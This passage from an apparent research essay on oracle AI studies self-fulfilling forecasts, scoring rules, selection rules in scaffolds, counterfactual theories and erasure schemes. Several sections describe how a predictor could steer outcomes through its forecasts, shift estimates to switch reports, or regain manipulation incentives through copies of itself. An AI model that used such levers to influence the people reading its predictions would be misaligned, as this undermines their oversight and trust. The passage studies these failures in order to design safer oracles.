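The proof does not guarantee that a correct prediction exists in every case. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) argues that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Jumps in the reaction function are a simpler reason that a correct prediction may not exist. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a surge in Covid-19 infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the surge. A forecast of 50% or less makes a surge certain and any higher forecast makes it impossible, so no forecast matches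 the actual chance of a surge.

For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing the answer with roughly the smallest gap between q and f(q). That rule is bad here because it selects a forecast of 50%, which is wrong by 50 points and causes a surge, over a forecast of 51%, which is wrong by 51 points and prevents one.

Boeken and colleagues instead split the forecast in two, with a 100% chance of a surge without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both parts are correct whatever the officials do. They prove that a causal diagram guarantees the existence of a correct forecast of this kind exactly when fixing the stated conditions leaves no connection between forecast and outcome. The officials still have to decide about distancing on its merits.

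### Answering at random

Randomness can also make consistent answers possible when programs ask about their own behaviour, as *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows. "Oracle" here is a term from computability theory for a black box that programs can consult. A query asks whether a program M returns 1 with probability greater than a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

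Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always returns 0, so the answer is wrong. Always answering no is also wrong, because the program then always returns 1. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition permits both answers in that case.

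Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy these conditions for all programs at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a version of the proof that uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's to maps that assign a set of values to each point. Kakutani's theorem applies because the range of odds permitted at the threshold fills in the jump that rules out Brouwer's.

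In the epidemic example, the system would flip a coin to answer yes or no to "is the chance of a surge above 50%?", and would publish only that answer. Officials would impose distancing only after a yes, so there would be a surge half the time, and the chance would be exactly 50%. However, each published answer would still turn out wrong, because officials would prevent the surge after a yes and allow it after a no. The oracle is right only about the probability before the coin lands. Officials who knew the answer came from a coin flip would have good reason to ignore it.

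Randomness doesn't make the answer unique either. If a program asks the same question about itself and returns whatever the oracle answers, an oracle that always answers yes is correct, and so is one that always answers no or one that flips a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues show that this applies to interacting agents in general. In a game between agents that consult the oracle, every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own) corresponds to some reflective oracle, so a game with several equilibria has several correct oracles.

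### When several answers would come true

Multiplicity is the harder problem, because consistency alone can't settle it. In an example from Heitzig, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. If the system publishes a single probability p, the chance of success becomes

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

If a forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 is released, the event's chance equals the forecast. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are stable, but 0.8 is unstable. A forecast of 0.78 leads to a chance of about 0.776, and a forecast of 0.82 leads to about 0.823, so a small error near 0.8 grows each time the forecast is corrected to match the resulting chance.

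Rounding can create the same problem even when there is only one exact answer. If the company's forecasts must be whole numbers, and a forecast of 10 leads to a profit of 10.2 while a forecast of 11 leads to 10.8, both forecasts are correct to the nearest whole number.

Squared error doesn't single out one answer in the founder's case because, as with the bank, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie with an expected error of 0.09, while 0.8 has an expected error of 0.16. A system that must release a self-consistent answer with the best score can therefore choose between a world where the startup will probably fail and one where it will probably succeed. Other scoring rules may break the tie, but not for reasons related to the founder. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others never scores best, so the best score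 always belongs to the lowest or highest self-consistent forecast.

If reports don't have to be self-consistent, the tie is between even more extreme reports. Telling the founder that she is certain to fail gives her a 5% chance of success, and telling her that she is certain to succeed gives her a 95% chance. Both reports have an expected squared error of 0.05, the lowest of any report.

### Why a score doesn't enforce consistency

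A self-consistent forecast may not score best, even if it is the only one. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function under which that forecast is the only self-consistent one, but another forecast scores better. Their construction works even when the world dampens the effect of forecasts, as it does for the company.

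With a yes-or-no event and squared error, the size of the distortion follows from the slope formula in the bank example. At the best-scoring forecast the slope is zero, unless that forecast is 0 or 1, so

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2).

The best-scoring forecast is wrong unless f is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 50%. Suppose 70% is the only self-consistent forecast, and each point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. The best-scoring forecast is then about 76.7%, while the true chance after publication is 71.3%. This error of about five points improves the expected score because the exaggerated forecast makes the event slightly easier to predict.

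In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear reaction functions, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average straight-line distance of 0.10 between the probabilities in the best-scoring forecast and those the forecast brought about. The reaction functions were artificial, so we can infer little about real markets from this figure, but errors of this kind clearly also occur outside contrived cases like the bank.

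A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. If designers know a limit on how strongly forecasts influence the event, they can choose an exponential rule that makes the highest-scoring forecast as accurate as they like. But the rule must penalize the same error far more at some probabilities than at others, and a trained system might forecast badly where the penalty is small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this accuracy guarantee has the same drawback. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrary accuracy, and when forecasts have only a weak influence, the unavoidable error grows in proportion to that influence.

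Designers can get self-consistent forecasts by not maximising the score, for instance by nudging each forecast towards the observed outcome. A prediction market in which every trader has little weight also ends up close to a self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such methods safer because nothing optimises the choice among self-consistent answers. However, the starting forecast still determines which answer is reached. If each new forecast is set to the probability that resulted from the previous one, the founder's forecasts fall from 0.4 to 0.31, then 0.23, and eventually 0.1, but rise to 0.9 if they start at 0.85.

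### Selection rules in the scaffold

Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose which answer to release. They require every selection step outside the predictor, including any choice among several self-consistent answers, to follow explicit, audited criteria. Acceptable criteria include calibration on the training data, the gap between q and f(q), and the predicted probability of a specified harm. This keeps any goal-directed selection in code that people can inspect, but Bengio and colleagues don't specify which criterion to use. In the founder example, the gap is zero at all three candidates, so it can't distinguish them.

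The scaffold can choose the answer with the least predicted harm. If the harm is the startup's failure, it releases 0.9. In the bank example, it releases a 10% chance of a run. Both seem like the right answers, but the choice depends on whose harm counts. Suppose the harm is that investors lose more than $10 million, and they invest that much only after reading 0.9. A forecast of 0.9 then leads to a 10% chance of harm and a forecast of 0.1 leads to none, so the scaffold releases 0.1.

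Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that specifying harm is a very difficult normative question, and that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. Choosing among three candidates puts little pressure on the definition, since even a bad one can only select one of three forecasts, each of which would come true if released. Over repeated choices, however, the scaffold could gain more control. In their random walk, where any announced chance between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes true, a scaffold that breaks every tie by predicted harm could steer the counter to the position with the lowest predicted harm. The scaffold would then have the kind of control that training denies the predictor, although its steering would be deliberate and open to audit.

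An oracle that abstains doesn't have to choose among self-consistent answers. In Heitzig's example, the startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle doesn't answer. Releasing 0.1 raises the chance of failure from 60% to 90%, which multiplies the odds of failure by six, so a reasonably strict guardrail would withhold that answer. Releasing 0.9 lowers the odds of failure, so the guardrail would allow it. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that cases where withholding is risky need separate analysis. The flood plain is one of those cases, since all 200 people drown if nobody publishes a forecast. Abstaining whenever several answers are self-consistent would also withhold answers in many of the cases where the oracle has the most influence.

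### Answering with a set

Heitzig objects that a prediction of what would happen if nobody read the answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig would let the oracle's answer influence the world, but would not let the oracle choose which answer to give. Under this proposal, the oracle reports a set C of values instead of a single number, and which set it must report is fixed in advance.

The natural first condition, that the outcome after announcing C should be in C, or f(C) ∈ C, is too weak to single out an answer. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy it but have no element in common, so there is no smallest solution. The full range from 0 to 1 always satisfies it but gives the founder no information. The condition also does not cover what happens if readers narrow the report, for instance by quoting only its top end.

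Strong self-consistency deals with these readers directly. It requires

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Each C′ is a narrower answer that someone might take from the report and act on. C must contain exactly the values that these answers lead to. The empty set is also a subset of C, so C always contains the baseline f(∅), the outcome when the oracle gives no information.

F(C) denotes the right-hand side. Enlarging C adds subsets and removes none, so F(C) never shrinks. This means that F is monotone, so it has a smallest fixed point by the Knaster–Tarski theorem.

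1. Call a set closed under reading if F(C) ⊆ C, so that no reading leads outside it. The full range qualifies.
2. Let C⊥ be the intersection of all sets that qualify. Since F is monotone, F(C⊥) is inside every one of them, and hence inside C⊥. So C⊥ qualifies too.
3. Applying F once more shows that F(C⊥) also qualifies. It must therefore contain C⊥.
4. Each set contains the other, so F(C⊥) = C⊥. Every strongly self-consistent set qualifies, so none is smaller.

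This proof works even if f is not continuous. In the epidemic example, suppose that a surge is certain without a forecast, and that officials who read an ambiguous report either impose distancing or don't. The smallest strongly self-consistent set is then {0, 1}. This answer exists even though no single forecast comes true, but officials learn from it only that a surge is either certain to happen or certain not to happen.

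#### From the baseline to the equilibrium

The computation starts with the baseline and repeatedly adds the outcomes of every reading of the values found so far. For the company, this produces 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and so on towards 10.5. The list never reaches 10.5, so Heitzig requires the set to include its limits. If investors respond only to the highest number in a report, the answer contains only these values and 10.5, with gaps between them.

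Requiring the answer to be an interval fills the gaps. Suppose that the reaction to a single number is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that announcing an interval never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. Then the smallest answer runs from the baseline to the self-consistent value reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast, starting at the baseline. For the company, the answer is "between 6 and 10.5".

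If investors read the interval as its midpoint, 8.25, the company earns a profit of 9.15. If they read it as 6 or 10.5, the profit is 7.8 or 10.5 respectively, and if everyone ignores the report, the profit is 6. All of these profits are in the interval, as promised. But no reading leads to a profit strictly between 6 and 7.8. The interval includes that range, which is 40% of its width, only because an interval can't have a gap.

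The calculation also finishes in practice if the system rounds the ends outwards. With one decimal place, the top end rises from 6 to 7.8, 8.9, 9.6, 10.0, 10.2, 10.4 and 10.5, where it stays.

The interval is unnecessary for the company, which has only one self-consistent forecast, 10.5. Publishing that number would give investors an exact prediction. The set must include the baseline even though the baseline stops being relevant once people act on the report.

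The method works best in cases like the random walk. If the counter is equally likely to go up or down when nobody publishes a forecast, the baseline is 1/2. Announcing 1/2 leaves it at 1/2, so the smallest set is {1/2}. The rule therefore selects the forecast that doesn't change the counter's odds from a continuous range of forecasts that would all come true.

#### Fractured and wide answers

The founder's case is messier. Heitzig assumes that she responds to the midpoint m of the reported range and that a wide range unsettles her. If w is the width of the range, her chance of success is

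f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4,

so vagueness pulls the chance towards 0.4. If the answer can be any closed set, the smallest one consists of everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a scatter of isolated points up to 0.40. This is awkward to report and would puzzle most investors. The fragments grow because the pull towards 0.4 takes some reactions outside the range that the interval theorem allows.

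Using an interval gives 0.1–0.4, which still leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. The calculation never reaches these optimistic forecasts because the baseline of 0.4 is below the tipping point at 0.8. Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the founder, this set runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which includes all three forecasts but is so wide that it is nearly useless.

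When people react against the forecast, the answer can be vacuous. On the flood plain, the baseline is 200 deaths and a forecast of 200 leads to none, so the smallest interval is "between 0 and 200 deaths". Heitzig's argument that a vacuous answer appears only when the indeterminacy is that wide holds for strongly self-consistent sets, but the flood plain has exactly one self-consistent forecast, 100 deaths. Releasing either 100 or the unread answer of 200 would be more informative, and releasing 200 would save everyone.

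### Whether a fixed rule removes the choice

Heitzig calls the rule agency-neutral because it leaves the system nothing to select. This is an advantage because no part of the system compares the outcomes of different releases when it answers, so there is no tie for a hidden preference to settle. The rule also treats success and failure symmetrically, since swapping their labels only mirrors the report.

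The founder's prospects nevertheless depend heavily on which rule the designers adopt. The last column below comes from the reaction function above.

| Rule | Answer released | Chance that the startup succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | none | 40% |
| Best squared error | 0 or 1 | 5% or 95% |
| Best squared error among self-consistent numbers | 0.1 or 0.9 | 10% or 90% |
| Least harm, counting failure as the harm | 0.9 | 90% |
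| Smallest interval | 0.1 to 0.4 | about 22% |
| Even-handed interval | 0.1 to 0.9 | about 41% |

The smallest interval cuts the founder's chance of success almost in half compared with silence. This effect follows predictably from a rule that somebody chose, although nobody intended the effect and the system didn't choose it. Heitzig accepts that choosing between the smallest set and the even-handed one is a real modelling decision. The decision to report intervals is also a modelling decision. Readers make some of the choice too, because the company's profit is 2.7 higher if a newspaper prints only the top end of the company's interval than if it prints only the bottom end.

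The rule is also neutral only if its inputs are. If the founder's baseline were 0.79, the interval theorem would give 0.1 to 0.79. At 0.81, it would give 0.81 to 0.9. A predictor with a stake in the outcome could switch between these reports by shifting its estimate of what happens after silence by two percentage points. Training without consequence signals is meant to prevent this, and a fixed selection rule can't replace it. The predictor also needs to know how people react to ranges. The 101 whole percentages form 5,151 intervals, and almost none of those will ever have been published. If the interval theorem's assumptions about readers hold, the predictor only needs to know how people react to single numbers.

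For these reasons, a fixed rule seems only to move the choice to the designer. That is still an improvement, because designers can publish the rule and critics can test it before the oracle answers anything. A least-harm rule has the same advantage and makes the value judgement easier to see. "Prefer the forecast that makes failure least likely" is plainly a decision about founders and investors, whereas a preference for the smallest closed interval looks technical, even though it leaves the founder 18 points worse off.

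The width of the set may be more useful than the set itself. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use a range of harm estimates to decide whether to release an answer, abstain or defer, instead of comparing one number with a threshold. A scaffold could do the same with a range of forecasts. Any answer from the even-handed set will do about equally well if the set is narrow. But if it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the choice of which answer to release will largely determine what happens to the startup, and people can make that choice themselves.

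## Whether "if the oracle had answered otherwise" has a definite meaning

Every selection rule in the scaffold relies on statements such as "if the system released 10.5, the company would earn 10.5". The system releases at most one forecast, so nearly all of these statements have false premises. The unread-answer question also has a false premise in the 99% of episodes where people do read the answer. Philosophers call such statements counterfactuals, using the word more broadly than Pearl does, and disagree about what makes one true.

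The premise doesn't specify which actual facts to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains this with an example from Nelson Goodman. A match that nobody struck would have lit if somebody had struck it, but only if the match was dry and there was oxygen in the room, and the premise includes neither condition. We can't keep every actual fact, because one of them is that the match didn't light. If we keep only the facts that would still hold if somebody had struck the match, we are explaining one counterfactual with another. Similarly, to work out what a forecast of 10.5 would have led to, we keep the company's baseline and drop the investors' actual reaction to 6, but the premise doesn't specify either choice.

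### The nearest world

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) gave similar answers. Both consider possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been, and rank them by how similar they are to the actual world. For Stalnaker, "if A, then C" is true when C holds in the most similar world where A holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* gives Lewis's condition as requiring that some world with both A and C be more similar to the actual world than any world with A but not C.

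The two accounts disagree about ties. Lewis's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* repeats, concerns the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Lewis says neither conditional is true, because worlds where both are Italian are as near to ours as worlds where both are French. Stalnaker says there is always a single nearest world, so one of the conditionals is true, but our idea of similarity is too vague to determine which.

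Suppose the company's baseline will be 4 or 8 with equal probability. If the system releases 6, the company will earn 6.4 or 9.2. On Lewis's account, "if the system released 6, the profit would be above 7" is false, and so is "if the system released 6, the profit would not be above 7". I think this does little harm to a predictor trained only on such questions, because the predictor replies with a probability. Its reply is 50% on both Stalnaker's account and Lewis's. A follower of Stalnaker can say that the first conditional has a 50% chance of being true, and a follower of Lewis can say that if the system released 6, there would be a 50% chance of a profit above 7.

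They also disagree about whether a nearest world always exists. Lewis asks us to imagine that a one-inch line was longer than an inch. However little we lengthen it, a world with a smaller increase would be nearer to the actual one, so no world is nearest. "If the oracle had announced more than 6" has a similar problem, because the result depends on how forecasts are rounded. If they are whole numbers, the next one up is 7, which leads to a profit of 8.4, but if they have one decimal place, it is 6.1, which leads to 7.86. Given-answer questions avoid this by stating q exactly, though they still leave open what else in the world would have been different.

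### Whether the evidence would have been different too

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives the example of Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But one could also argue that Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. The second argument is called backtracking, because it reasons from a change in the present to a change in the past. Lewis thinks that either reading can be right in a suitable context, but that we normally hold the past fixed.

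The same two readings apply to an oracle. Suppose it copies its forecast from records that show the company's baseline plus an error. The baseline is 6 and the error is zero, so the oracle forecasts 6. We can then ask what would have happened if it had forecast 10.

| What would have been different | Baseline | Error | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the error | 6 | 4 | 10.2 |
| both, by equal amounts | 8 | 2 | 11.6 |
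| only the baseline | 10 | 0 | 13 |

The first row matches an intervention, because the error affects only the forecast. In the other two rows, the supposition also changes the company. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) defines this second kind of reasoning for causal models. An intervention cuts the link between the forecast and its causes. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and traces all changes to the background variables, so the forecast's causes may change along with its effects. Someone still has to specify which background variables would have changed, and the table shows that this choice can change the answer by 2.8.

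Similarity alone doesn't rule out backtracking. In an example from *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), two people throw rocks at a bottle, and only the first person's rock hits it. A modeller can decide that the nearest world where the second person doesn't throw is one where neither does. Then the bottle would have survived if the second person hadn't thrown, even though that person's rock missed. Models that correspond strictly to a causal model without loops exclude such results. Writing do(...) in a given-answer question therefore rules out backtracking, which the words "if the answer were 10" do not.

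Lewis also considers a method that holds the past fixed by stipulation. We keep history as it was until shortly before the time of the premise, make the smallest change that lets the premise come true, and then let events follow the laws of nature. The change has to start slightly before the time of the premise because a match lying a foot from the box must cross that distance before it can strike the box.

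For an oracle, which answers change depends on when the run-up starts. If the change happens as the text travels to the screen, only the profit forecast is different. If it happens earlier, while the oracle is reading the accounts, its other answers change too. With a 25% tax rate, for example, it would forecast a profit of 10 and a tax bill of 2.5, and investors would see two forecasts that support each other.

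Lewis thought this recipe too narrow, partly because it needs a premise about a particular time and so can't handle "if kangaroos had no tails". I think the narrowness makes it a good test for oracle designs. The premise "if the screen had been blank at noon on Monday" passes, but "if nobody could build oracles", which *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers, fails.

Lewis wanted the fixed past to follow from similarity rather than stipulation, and whether it does is still disputed. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that Lewis's analysis fails to make the past fixed in many ordinary cases that involve irreversible processes. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, sees no difficulty in allowing forward and backward conditionals together. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, points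 out that if the laws of nature are deterministic, standard theories can't allow both that the laws would still have held and that the universe would have started out the same if you had chosen differently.

Designers can stipulate that the past stays fixed without settling this dispute. But a predictor trained on human writing may not follow the stipulation, because people sometimes hold the past fixed and sometimes backtrack, meaning they infer that the past would have been different too. Lewis notes that "would have to have been" tends to signal backtracking, so the wording of a question could change the predictor's answer.

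### What happens instead of reading

The condition "nobody reads the forecast" doesn't specify what happens instead. The following table applies the company's reaction rule to four possibilities, with assumed reactions in the last three.

| What happens instead | What investors go by | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| a routine random draw hides the forecast | nothing | 6 |
| the oracle refuses to answer | the refusal, which alarms them as much as a forecast of 0 | 4.2 |
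| nobody ever built the oracle | a rival's forecast of 6 | 7.8 |
| a simpler oracle answers instead | last year's profit of 5 | 7.2 |

The last row follows a suggestion in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. A simple substitute with fixed outputs keeps people in the hypothetical world from looking for another oracle, so the main oracle has to predict only how they respond to the substitute. The prediction then depends on what the substitute announces, which the main oracle must not be able to control.

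"Nobody reads it" covers all these cases, so it works like a long list joined by "or". People who hear "if the left or the right switch were up, the light would be on" usually conclude that the left switch alone would be enough. Nearest-world accounts don't support that inference in general, and the encyclopedia's entry on these debates gives a counterexample. If Spain had joined either the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis, but it doesn't follow that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis.

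In the same way, "if nobody read the forecast, the company would earn 6" can be true because a hidden forecast is the nearest possibility, even though a refusal would lead to 4.2. A guardrail compares releasing an answer with refusing to give one, so its baseline should be 4.2, not the 6 from the erasure scheme. An average of the two doesn't work either. If nine in ten unread forecasts are hidden and one in ten is a refusal, the average profit is 5.82, which is wrong in both cases.

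Heitzig uses f(∅) for a refusal and Bengio and colleagues use "noprediction", but neither symbol determines what readers infer from a refusal. A card game in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows why refusals are usually informative. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants p to be small.

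If Alice shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob learns that any hidden card is high and she loses $1 on each of them, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% every time and she loses only 25 cents. She has to hide the low cards too, so that hiding a card doesn't reveal that it is high. A guardrail that withholds only alarming forecasts has the same problem as showing every low card, because investors will learn to treat a missing forecast as alarming. Random erasure avoids this because it hides forecasts regardless of whether they are good or bad.

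The erasure scheme of Armstrong and O'Rourke also specifies the replacement event by making it happen. In an erased episode, the premise that nobody reads the answer is true. For both Stalnaker and Lewis, no world is nearer to the actual world than the actual world itself, so a conditional with a true premise is true or false according to what actually happens. The scoring program can therefore look up the profit without a theory of similarity. In episodes where someone reads the answer, the premise is false, but the draw selects the erased episodes at random, so their average profit is a fair estimate for the rest.

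The physical event that erases a forecast gives the counterfactual a definite meaning only if theconditions around it are also specified. Designers still have to decide what to tell investors when a forecast is erased, whether other oracles keep running, and what users may do next. The erasure rate matters too. A company with a quarterly forecast and a 1% erasure rate loses a forecast about once every 25 years. Investors who have relied on the forecast for that long may take a missing one as bad news, and the erased episodes would then reflect their alarm at its absence.

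### When the premise contradicts a calculation

An oracle is a program, and many programs always return the same output for the same input, so the oracle's answer may not be an event that could have gone differently, as the discussion so far has assumed. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) represents a language model at temperature zero, the setting that removes randomness from its choice of words, as a function Y = f(X) with no background noise. We can find what the model would output for a different input by computing f. But supposing a different output for the same input contradicts a mathematical fact, because there is no noise to change. A conditional with a premise like this is called a logical counterfactual.

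Suppose the oracle forecasts profit by averaging 4 and 8, which gives 6, and we ask what would happen if it returned 10.5 from the same numbers. If we imagine that the average of 4 and 8 is 10.5, every accountant who works it out by hand should get 10.5 too. If we instead imagine that only the oracle's result changes, it is no longer the same program.

Ordinary probability doesn't help. If the oracle is certain that it will answer 6, the answer 10.5 has probability zero, and the chance of a profit above 7 given that answer is

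P(profit above 7 and answer 10.5) / P(answer 10.5) = 0/0,

which is undefined.

#### The five-and-ten problem

Reasoning by logical proof can be worse, because it may produce a definite but absurd answer. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and whose only goal is to maximize money. The agent A and its universe U are both programs, and each can refer to the other's code. U returns whatever amount A takes. A spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A takes 5, U returns x, and if A takes 10, U returns y". If it finds one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

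It seems obvious that A will take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if A takes 5, U returns 5, and if A takes 10, U returns 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. A searches for long enough to find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, A takes the $5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A doesn't take the $10. In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
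5. Steps 1 to 4 amount to a proof that if P is provable, then P is true.
6. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove this about a sentence, it can also prove the sentence itself. So P is provable.
7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

A rejects the $10 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That statement is true only because A rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, and neither does experience, since A never takes the $10.

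A badly designed scaffold could make the same mistake. Suppose it releases 10.5 unless it can prove that releasing 6 would lead to a higher profit. If it can reason about its own code, the same steps prove that releasing 6 leads to a profit of 7.8 and releasing 10.5 leads to a profit of 0. It then releases 6, and the company earns 2.7 less than it could have.

The version of A above favours the $5 as soon as it finds a suitable proof. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that starts with the shortest proofs and accepts the first one it finds about both options. In this simple universe, that agent finds the legitimate proof and takes the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and making the universe harder to predict lengthens the legitimate proof much more than the spurious ones, because the legitimate proof has to cover all the complications.

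Assuming that a real agent is always slightly uncertain about its own behaviour, as people often suggest, makes the probabilities defined but not necessarily sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it expects that going right would mean it was insane, with many other bad consequences. An oracle could reason the same way about its forecasts. Suppose 10.5 could appear only through a hardware fault that the operators would announce. Investors would then ignore the number and the company would earn 6, so the oracle would reply that a forecast of 10.5 leads to 6, even though the forecast would come true if investors believed it.

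#### What a theory would have to supply

Nearest-world accounts don't solve the problem, because no possible world makes the premise true. In *Counterpossibles*, Williamson says the orthodox view is that every conditional with an impossible premise is true, or at least not false. He defends that view and argues that the apparent exceptions come from a fallible rule of thumb. If he is right, "if this program returned 10.5 on this input, the company would earn 10.5" and "if it did, the company would earn nothing" are both true, so a scaffold couldn't use such conditionals to compare forecasts.

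A theory of logical counterfactuals would have to specify which other mathematical facts change when we suppose that a program returns something it doesn't. In the averaging example, it would have to determine whether the accountants' results change too. It would have to make some conditionals false, and it couldn't imply that an option is bad merely because the program doesn't choose it. When applied to an oracle, the theory's results should also match what would happen if people read the answer in question. Demski and Garrabrant list logical counterfactuals as an open problem.

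They also point out that the right answers seem easy from outside the problem. Whoever writes down the five-and-ten problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can substitute a different agent, which the agent can't do from the inside. An oracle's designers are on the outside, so they may be able to avoid logical counterfactuals altogether.

### Changing the message instead of the calculation

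The most direct way to give the counterfactual a definite meaning is to intervene on the message channel and leave the computation alone. The program still calculates 6, but the screen shows 10.5. This isn't contradictory, because somebody could physically change the text on the screen. Bengio and colleagues use separate symbols for the predictor's estimate and the released answer, so they can set one without the other. Intervening on the channel also blocks backtracking, since overwriting a screen gives no evidence about the company. However, the intervention gives no information about how investors would react to 10.5, and it assumes that they can't check the number. An investor who ran the same program would get 6 and might distrust the screen.

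In Heitzig's version, ordinary search code supplies a hypothetical report, and a neural network predicts what would follow if people read it. The report is an outside input to the network, which computes a function that has a value for every input. Heitzig notes that conditioning on the report and intervening on it give the same result, as long as the network doesn't model the process that generates the report. The 0/0 and the spurious proof don't arise, because the network isn't reasoning about its own output.

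It settles what the question means, but the network can still learn the wrong answer. For instance, if a well-informed forecaster chose the reports in its training records, the network might treat a high report as a sign of a strong company. A capable network might also infer that the scaffold chooses reports based on the network's own predictions, in which case the condition for Heitzig's equivalence no longer holds.

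Randomising the output gives every answer a positive probability, so conditioning on any answer is meaningful. Unlike the other two methods, it also produces real outcomes. Demski and Garrabrant call this method epsilon-exploration and stress that the agent mustn't be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices. They suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of what it will do next.

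The result of a random action can still differ from the result of the same action taken deliberately. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but an applicant disposed to steal wouldn't get the job. Similarly, if investors know that 1% of forecasts are random, a forecast of 15 for our company looks like one of the random ones. If they ignore it, the company earns 6, whereas it would have earned 13.2 if they had believed it.

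Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasure combines an intervention on the channel with randomisation. A random draw determines whether the message is erased. Any erasure happens after the program has finished, so nobody has to suppose that the program returned something else. If the message is erased, the investors see no number, so they don't face a strange one.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers putting the hypothetical into the oracle's beliefs instead, by building an oracle whose model of the world doesn't include people reading its predictions. This would be safer in one respect, because a system that doesn't represent its ability to affect the world has no incentive to try. But it would be hard to build, because developers would have to remove all the model's information about itself, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model couldn't infer it. Even the fact that machines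 can make predictions might be enough for the model to infer what it is.

### Copies of the same program

Changing the oracle's message doesn't change the calculation behind it, which is a problem if the same calculation also runs elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 investment firms ask the same deterministic oracle about the company. When a random draw hides one firm's answer, the other 999 firms can still read the same number in theirs. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being hidden, the chance that all 1,000 are hidden together is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

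The erasure argument requires the expected outcome in erased episodes to be the same whatever the oracle says. If every erased copy has a twin whose answer people read, that expected outcome is instead 4.2 + 0.6o. The erased answer doesn't cause anything, but it shows what the twin answered. This differs from the earlier case of two separate oracles because here the answers must match, and the oracle may know that they must.

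The oracle's best answer then depends on whether it treats its twin's answer as fixed. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, suppose the twin has announced a 90% chance of a run. An oracle that takes this as fixed will also answer 90%, which is correct. An oracle that expects its twin to match whatever it says can compare all possible answers as if people read its own, and it scores best by announcing that a run is certain. Erasure was supposed to remove the incentive to give that answer, but the incentive returns even though nothing has leaked and the erased answer has no causal path to the bank.

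A weaker correlation reduces the incentive without removing it. If the oracle expects its twin's forecast to move by a fraction c of any change in its own, the slope of the expected squared error at 90% is about −0.51c. Any positive c gives the oracle a reason to go above 90%. (This follows from applying the earlier slope formula to the twin.)

Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself and that this control drops off sharply for programs that are merely similar, but nobody has worked out how it would drop off. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that game theory usually holds the other agents' policies fixed when one agent considers changing its own. This can be inaccurate when the policies are functionally related, so the paper explicitly includes the relation in the counterfactual. Under its definition,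 mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Although people usually welcome cooperation in that game, an oracle's designers have good reason to fear it.

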